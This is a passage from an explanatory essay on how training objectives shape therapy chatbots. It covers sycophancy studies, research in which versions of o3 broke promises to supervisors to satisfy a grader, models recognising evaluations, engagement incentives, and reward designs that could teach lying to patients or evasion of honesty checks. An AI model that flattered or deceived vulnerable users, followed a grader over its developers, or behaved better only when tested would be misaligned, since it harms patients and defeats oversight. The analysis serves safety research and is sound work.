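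This happens because a model that can distinguish the 20 users in 1,000 who like encouragement from the 980 who don't can please them all. A model that encourages everyone pleases only the 20, and one that encourages nobody pleases only the 980. Results were similar when the descriptions did not say that users in the smaller group were gullible, so the model could use other clues. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about them, but therapy patients tell a chatbot a great deal about their weaknesses.

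Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem. They don't include the clues that trigger the harmful replies, and the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same on them as the original. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning didn't expose the problem either, since it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

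Real patients may behave differently from the simulated ones, since many people tempted to relapse would thank a chatbot for talking them out of it. The researchers answer that a model can learn to give bad advice even if only a small minority of users reward it. Any large chatbot probably has such a minority, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the same result. The therapy chats also consisted of a single reply, and the models were small, although the researchers found similar behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters.

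### How flattering replies affect users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done. Human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models did so 47 percentage points more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

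*Science* published the study in March 2026 with a slightly larger gap of 49 percentage points. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, an article about AI flattery, notes that English-language reports misstated this as "49% more often". That would put the models at about 58%, but the actual figure is about 88%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read one AI reply about it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings of the flattering AI and of the conflict differed from the comparison group's. The first two rows give differences in points on a 7-point scale.

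| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. A scoring model trained on their ratings would learn to give those replies higher scores. According to Lee, the share of people who apologized or admitted fault also fell from 75% to 50% on an exploratory measure in the published study.

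Some of this difference may come from the comparison group. In the first experiment, the other reply told people they were in the wrong, so the gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that gave several points of view without taking sides. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those in the neutral group did, and were just as willing to see the other side. The benefit of honest disagreement may therefore be larger than the harm of flattery, at least in a single conversation.

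Ibrahim's team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, an effect size of 0.20). They also had a weaker preference, by 0.37 points, for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI, but they spent just as much time with other people. The effects were small, and the trial did not measure symptoms of anxiety or depression.

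In another experiment by the same team, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering AI, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. Nearly half chose one of the others, but a model trained on everyone's pooled choices would tend to flatter them too.

Flattery also makes the high alliance scores that chatbots receive harder to interpret. In a further experiment, people rated the flattering AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support (effect size 0.54) and for making them feel valued (0.73), but no higher for practical advice. Training a therapy chatbot to raise its bond scores might therefore make it more flattering without improving treatment.

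### Later training and the grader

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can grade automatically, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that this training can teach a model to do what the grader rewards even when its developers want something else (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The grader normally rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created a conflict between the two to see which one the model followed.

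They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3 from the same training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. A second copy of each got documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete its coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

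| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents had taught it about the grader. The pattern was similar when the model could falsify a report. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters like quotation marks more often. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, the results changed much less during training.

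This evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, mostly on short programming exercises, so it doesn't show that therapy chatbots flatter patients. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might follow graders when coding but not in conversation. Following a grader is also different from pleasing a patient. If the grader penalizes exaggerated recovery rates, a model that follows it will give accurate ones.

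The finding matters more for how we test a therapy chatbot, because a model that gives honest forecasts only when a conversation resembles a graded one could pass every test and still exaggerate to patients. Its developers would also need to check real conversations, or use tests that the model cannot distinguish from them.

### Engagement as an objective

A developer can also reward a chatbot for keeping people engaged, measured by how many messages they send or how often they come back. This is a poor objective for care, because patients who get better often need less of it. If the woman with social anxiety recovers in week six and stops writing, she will score far lower on engagement than the man with OCD who asks about door handles 20 times a day.

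In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who regularly used general chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Many had turned to a chatbot because therapy cost too much or because they didn't want to burden their friends. They valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged. But some conversations lasted up to four hours, and one man described something like withdrawal when he cut back.

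Several participants called the chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. They also found conversations hard to end, because the chatbot kept ending its replies with another question. One participant told it to stop and still got one more message. Another said its questions had made her "spiral worse" until she talked to a human therapist.

Vecchione and colleagues blame chatbots' closing questions on companies' interest in engagement, but interviews with users can't show what a company rewarded in training. Models might have learned to ask these questions because raters liked attentive replies, and good therapists ask questions too. The participants were few and self-selected, and the researchers make no claims about clinical outcomes.

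According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the company compares new versions of its models in small trials with users, using measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and "usage patterns". A developer that releases whichever version people use most is selecting for engagement, even if it never rewards engagement in training. OpenAI does not say how much weight it gives to usage.

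### Sycophancy in newer models

Developers have since reduced sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. In October 2025, it also introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT when it updated GPT-5. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced users' delusions less, but both problems remained substantial.

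Anthropic measures sycophancy in its Claude models as part of a broader audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, one AI model puts the tested model through about 2,300 simulated sessions, and another scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions.

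A related test is closer to a long conversation with a patient. Anthropic took conversations about subjects such as suicide and self-harm in which older models had sometimes responded badly, and had newer models take over partway through. The test is difficult because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

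In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that the new model gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. This matters for patients because needlessly discouraging replies can cause a nocebo effect. A test that counts only flattery would show the improvement but miss the increase in these replies.

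A search found no comparable sycophancy scores for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Even good scores would be hard to interpret, because models increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic has given little indication of whether this makes the models behave better or worse. If it makes them behave better, audits will overstate how honest the models are with real users, and the error may grow with each new model.

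## Training objectives that could separate support from manipulation

Training a therapy chatbot on people's approval can reward exaggeration, so a developer might instead score its replies by how much better patients feel weeks later. That would remove much of the incentive to please patients who aren't improving, but training could still reward lying to them, because false hope can also make people feel better.

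### One question under four objectives

Suppose that before her first exercise, the woman with social anxiety asks whether the course will work. About half the people who take it recover. The chatbot can answer in one of three ways, and it keeps the tone of that answer for the rest of the course.

- Flat: "About half of people recover. I can't tell you whether you will."
- Encouraging: "About half of people recover. Let's find an exercise small enough to try this week."
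- False: "Nine in ten people like you recover. You're going to be fine."

The table shows what might follow. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | Her rating of it at the time (0 to 10) | Fall in anxiety after ten weeks (points out of 100) | Recovery rate she believes | Error in her belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 16 | 40% | 10 |
| Encouraging | 7 | 19 | 50% | 0 |
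| False | 9 | 21 | 80% | 30 |

She takes the flat reply as a polite warning, so she ends up too pessimistic even though every word of it was true.

A developer who rewards immediate approval uses only her rating. One who rewards symptom relief uses only the fall in anxiety. A developer who also cares about the truth could subtract a penalty for false belief:

score = fall in anxiety − w × error in belief

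Here w is how many points of relief the developer would give up to avoid one percentage point of error. Alternatively, the developer could reward relief but exclude any reply that fails a fixed honesty requirement by stating or implying something the evidence contradicts. With w at 0.1, the scores are as follows.

| Reply | Approval | Relief | Relief minus penalty | Relief with honesty required |
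|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Encouraging | 7 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| False | 9 | 21 | 18 | Not allowed |

Rewarding a chatbot for either approval or relief favours the lie. The result for relief is more troubling, because the developer has chosen the goal that patients and doctors share and measured it over ten weeks, but still ends up training the chatbot to deceive.

### How relief can outweigh a penalty

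The penalty works only narrowly in this table. If w were 0.05, the lie would lose 1.5 points instead of 3 and score 19.5, above the encouraging reply's 19. As in preference training, a small advantage in score can lead a model to give the higher-scoring reply almost every time.

A weight that suits the average patient can also fail for an unusual one. A deeply pessimistic man might improve by 24 points after the lie and by 19 after the encouraging reply. With w at 0.1, the lie would score 21, more than the encouraging reply. A model that could recognize such patients would be honest with most people and lie to those with the least hope, and tests on typical patients would not reveal the lies. The model that Williams and colleagues trained similarly learned to single out gullible users.

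If the developer set w to 4, the penalty for the lie would be 120 points, more than the whole anxiety scale. But each percentage point of misunderstanding would then count as much as four points of anxiety, and the chatbot might score higher by drilling the woman in statistics than by helping her speak in meetings.

The honesty requirement avoids this problem because it doesn't weigh errors against relief. The chatbot could not tell the lie even if it would cure her. But the requirement has to apply to each reply. If the developer only required the average error to be at most three percentage points, the chatbot could mislead one patient in ten by 30 points as long as it misled nobody else.

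In training, a developer can approximate an honesty requirement by giving every reply that fails an honesty check a score far below anything an honest reply could earn, such as −1,000. If the check missed one lie in ten at random, a lie worth 21 points when undetected would average about −898, so it would still score worse than an honest reply. No amount of relief could outweigh the requirement, but the model might find a kind of lie that the check always misses. For example, "Almost everyone who finishes this course recovers" would be misleading if it were true only because people who aren't improving drop out. Training changes what a model tends to do but doesn't guarantee that any one reply is honest, so a developer could also run the check on each reply before the patient sees it.

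### What honesty might cost patients

In this example, the honesty requirement reduces the woman's relief by two points and the pessimistic man's by five. Someone who cares most about suffering could reasonably object that the developer is keeping itself blameless by letting patients suffer more. A penalty for dishonesty would at least allow a lie when a great deal is at stake.

People with a diagnosed condition improved by about half a standard deviation more with an open-label placebo, which they knew to be inert, than without it. In one pain experiment, a well-explained open-label placebo did not differ in effect from a deceptive one. Much of the benefit of hope therefore probably doesn't depend on deception.

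That doesn't show that honesty preserves the full benefit. The explanation patients usually get with an open placebo overstates its effect, and an accurate one might work less well. A small loss would also be hard to detect. If anxiety scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, a loss of two points is a standardized effect of 0.14, and a trial would need about 780 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Most open-placebo trials had fewer than 100 people in total.

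It seems unwise to let a chatbot decide which patients need a lie. It can't know beforehand whether a patient who is promised recovery will get better or will blame himself when the promise fails. The chatbot can also usually offer hope by saying something true. If a patient asks whether he will ever feel better, it can tell him that many people who once felt as he does have recovered.

A chatbot also doesn't have to state the odds of recovery to meet the requirement. If the woman says she would rather not know them, it can talk about this week's exercise instead, because declining to hear a fact is different from believing something false.

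### Why reported relief is a poor target

So far the example has assumed that the woman's anxiety fell as much as she reported, but the developer sees only her questionnaire answers. Suppose three of the 21 points of improvement she reports after the lie come from her wish to prove the chatbot right. Her true improvement is then 18 points, one less than after the encouraging reply, but training on her answers would still favour the lie. Similarly, training a model on patients' reports in the asthma trial described earlier would have done little to make it favour the real drug over the placebo inhaler.

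A chatbot can also influence questionnaire answers directly, because it talks to the person who gives them. Without lying, it could remind her of her progress just before the questionnaire arrives, or suggest that she fill it in after a good day.

Natural recovery is less of a problem for training than for judging whether a product works. Suhas and colleagues point out that a fall in symptom scores doesn't show whether the AI or time was responsible. But if the developer randomly varies the kind of reply, natural recovery should be about the same for each kind, so it cancels out in the comparison. Expectation differs between the kinds of reply, so it does not cancel out.

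Developers can't simply drop self-reports, since anxiety is largely a matter of how someone feels. But they can have someone other than the chatbot collect the answers, without giving the chatbot the schedule. They can also count things a user does, such as how many meetings she spoke up in, and ask an interviewer who hasn't seen the chatbot's replies to rate her anxiety.

### Measuring belief, recovery, reliance and endorsement

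To measure belief accuracy, researchers could survey a random sample of users a day or two after a conversation. They could ask how many out of 100 people who take the course recover, how likely the user is to recover, and whether anyone has tested the exercise. The error is the gap between the answers and the evidence. Where a forecast affects recovery, the correct figure is the one that is still accurate after patients have heard it. Another group should get the same facts in a plain leaflet, because people misunderstand even accurate information and not all of the error should be attributed to the chatbot.

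A model could pass this test by stating the correct figure once and then undermining it. If it tells a patient that half of people recover but that it has a special feeling about her, she may answer "50" to the general question and still feel certain she will be cured. Researchers therefore need to ask about her own chances too. They should also vary the questions, because otherwise the model may learn to rehearse the answers with her.

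It is easier to check what a chatbot says than what patients believe. Suhas and colleagues propose planting false clinical statements in therapy dialogues and testing whether a detector finds them. They give "PTSD typically resolves within two weeks without treatment" as an example of a dangerous statement. Such a test would measure how well a developer's honesty check works, but it would miss false impressions created with true statements.

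Developers also need to measure outcomes late enough to show whether a benefit lasts. Suhas and colleagues cite a review of 18 chatbot trials in which the benefits peaked at about eight weeks and had largely disappeared three months after treatment. A developer who scored replies at eight weeks would have rewarded gains that soon faded. But when one result arrives months after hundreds of replies, it is hard to tell which replies helped. A model could also improve its average outcome by encouraging patients who are doing badly to leave, unless the developer follows up everyone who started.

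Reliance is difficult to infer from how much someone uses a chatbot, because people may use it more when they are having a hard week. Testing whether the woman can do without it would be more informative. She could agree at the start to go without the chatbot for a few randomly chosen weeks, while researchers record whether she still does her exercises and whether she talks to anyone else about them. If the developer instead rewarded low use, the model could score well by being cold and driving people away without helping them.

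Reflective endorsement means that a patient still approves of how the chatbot influenced her after learning what it did. A researcher would show her the replies, the true figures and the effect the developer hoped for, then ask whether she would want the same treatment again. Patients who have recovered may be too forgiving, so researchers should ask some people before the outcome is clear and include those who did not get better. The chatbot shouldn't write the explanation, since it could persuade patients to approve of a lie. Many patients may also not want to know what the chatbot did, as the Stockholm trial found.

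These measures correspond roughly to the tests of truth, disclosure, endorsement and freedom to leave in the section on manipulation. Putting all of them into the reward signal would reward the model for gaming each one. It may be better to reward relief, subject to an honesty requirement, and keep at least the belief survey out of training as an independent check. If the survey shows patients' beliefs becoming less accurate while the model still appears to meet the honesty requirement, the model has probably found a way around that requirement.

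### What developers' rules say

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, bans even white lies (OpenAI, 2025). In an example close to the woman's question, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The rules forbid the answer "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry", because the model would be lying to reduce his anxiety. The model may instead say that nobody can predict her response, then offer to talk about how people rebuild trust.

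The same version barred models from steering users towards an agenda of their own through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. That wording does not clearly cover a company's agenda, such as selling subscriptions. The rules also barred models from any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human relationships. When a user says he is lonely, a model may offer to talk but may not say that talking to him makes it happy.

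No developer or user could switch off the rule on human relationships, but either could override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the model correctly deflects a question about it. OpenAI added that misleading people in this way might break its separate usage policies. Still, a therapy company that wanted its chatbot to promise recovery would have faced a default rather than a fixed requirement. A patient who asks to hear only encouragement is different, because she is waiving a protection meant for her own benefit.

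OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as organized around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, but most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

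A new passage in OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is directly relevant to the choice of objective. It criticizes models that optimize for "immediate approval" and asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A chatbot therefore couldn't justify the "nine in ten" lie by predicting that the woman would thank it later. Mowshowitz considers the new version of the spec similar to the old one overall, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

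Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach with Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company moved from a simple list of principles to a "constitution" meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. Good character could help where no rule against lying applies. For example, the man who fears catching HIV from a door handle is harmed by repeated reassurance even though every answer is true. But compliance is harder to check, because testers who agree that "nine in ten" is false may still disagree about what a caring person would have said. Kindness and honesty can also conflict when a patient is frightened, so a developer who relies on character has to decide which comes first.

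### Training and tests for emotional reliance

The clearest published result on training a model to discourage reliance comes from an October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained its default GPT-5 model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, which covered distress in general as well as reliance. The update reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's desired behavior by 65% to 80%.

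That is a large improvement, but a relative one. If 10% of replies had fallen short before, between 2% and 3.5% would do so afterwards. The figure also measures only the replies, not their effect on people, so a lonely man could still end up talking to no one but a chatbot that phrases every reply as the experts recommend.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a public mental health test that goes beyond emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop it, and that it covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting somebody else. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October safety report, list it alongside tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies about mental health.

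Researchers can use simulated users to test longer conversations, where some problems first appear. Suhas and colleagues cite a study of 27 models in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 during hostile medical conversations. But a simulated user can't come to depend on a chatbot over a month or neglect her friends. Researchers have to follow real people to find out whether that happens, as in the MIT and British trials.

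Researchers in this field rarely measure health outcomes. Suhas and colleagues report that only 16% of studies of language-model chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 50% of studies of older rule-based chatbots. They describe one chatbot that satisfied 79% of its users although nobody had shown that it worked.

### Rules and reward terms

A written rule affects a model only if a developer trains the model to follow it or includes it in the model's instructions. One way to train the model is to have a second model grade replies against the rule and add the grade to the reward. The rule is then one weighted term in the reward, and terms for the user's relief or approval can outweigh it. A company can therefore publish an absolute ban on kind lies and still train a model that treats the ban as only a preference.

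Constantin reports that OpenAI has admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic has found a similar gap in its own model. Its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by Willison, found that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These two topics were exceptions among those studied, but people are likely to discuss relationships with a therapist too.

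Reward terms can register small differences, such as a reply that is slightly too optimistic, and can reflect results that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. If patients who hear a certain true phrase tend to stop doing their exercises, a relief score can reflect that. Rules are better for requirements that a developer never wants to weigh against other goals, and anybody can read them and complain when a model breaks them. It would be sensible to combine the two, using a rule to decide which replies count as honest and reward terms to choose among those replies. The developer would then have to publish how often the model breaks the rule, since readers can't learn that from the rule's wording.

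### Clinical products and general assistants

A supervised clinical product has a known purpose. Its patients can agree to answer follow-up questionnaires and to spend weeks without the chatbot, and a clinician can step in when somebody gets worse. The developer can therefore measure relief over months and train the chatbot to increase it, while requiring the chatbot to be honest. The chatbot can also let a patient stay distressed during an exposure exercise because her treatment plan calls for it.

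A general assistant usually has none of this information. Vecchione and colleagues' study was open to users of purpose-built mental health chatbots, but all 18 participants used general ones. Most had started with tasks such as work or school assignments and drifted into personal matters without noticing. They had no first appointment at which anyone could have recorded their symptoms or asked for consent. Vecchione and colleagues also argue that good results from purpose-built chatbots don't carry over to general ones, which have no therapeutic purpose or structured supervision.

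Symptom relief is therefore a poor objective for a general assistant, even apart from the problem of lies. The developer would have to guess at symptoms from conversations, and a user who stops mentioning her anxiety may have recovered, given up or gone elsewhere. The developer can require honesty with every user because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis. To assess reliance, the developer can run trials with volunteers and look for warning signs in ordinary use, such as people cancelling plans to keep talking. Even rare harms matter, because OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and a problem that affects one user in a thousand would affect a million people.

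A clinical product built on a general model inherits that model's training. If the model has learned to calm everyone down, the company may have to retrain it before it can guide exposure therapy. The company can reasonably loosen the rule on comfort for that purpose, but not the rule on honesty, because exposure therapy doesn't require telling patients a false recovery rate.

### Who should set the objective

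At present, the company that trains the model mostly decides. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, other developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape", and Constantin reports that it has asked the public where they disagree with the latest version. People can comment usefully on published rules but not on the weights in a reward signal that nobody outside the company has seen, and those weights may matter more.

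Companies know their systems best, but they gain when people keep using them. Vecchione and colleagues argue that accountability should apply to design and incentives rather than to individual replies or responses to a crisis. To apply this, a regulator could ask a company what it rewarded in training and which measurements it used to decide whether to release a new version.

Clinicians are better placed to judge which measures of relief are meaningful and when discomfort is part of the treatment. But they should not set the goal alone. The woman on the course may care more about speaking in meetings than about her questionnaire score, and it is her choice whether to accept some remaining anxiety in exchange for needing no help.

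The therapy company shouldn't decide how honest the AI is, because the company benefits if a patient believes too much in her treatment, and she can't easily detect it. A regulator or professional body could set a minimum standard of honesty, as happens with medicine labels. The patient could still choose not to hear her odds of improving. She could even ask the AI to be unrealistically cheerful, if she asks while she is calm and can change her mind later, but the company shouldn't be able to ask for this on her behalf.
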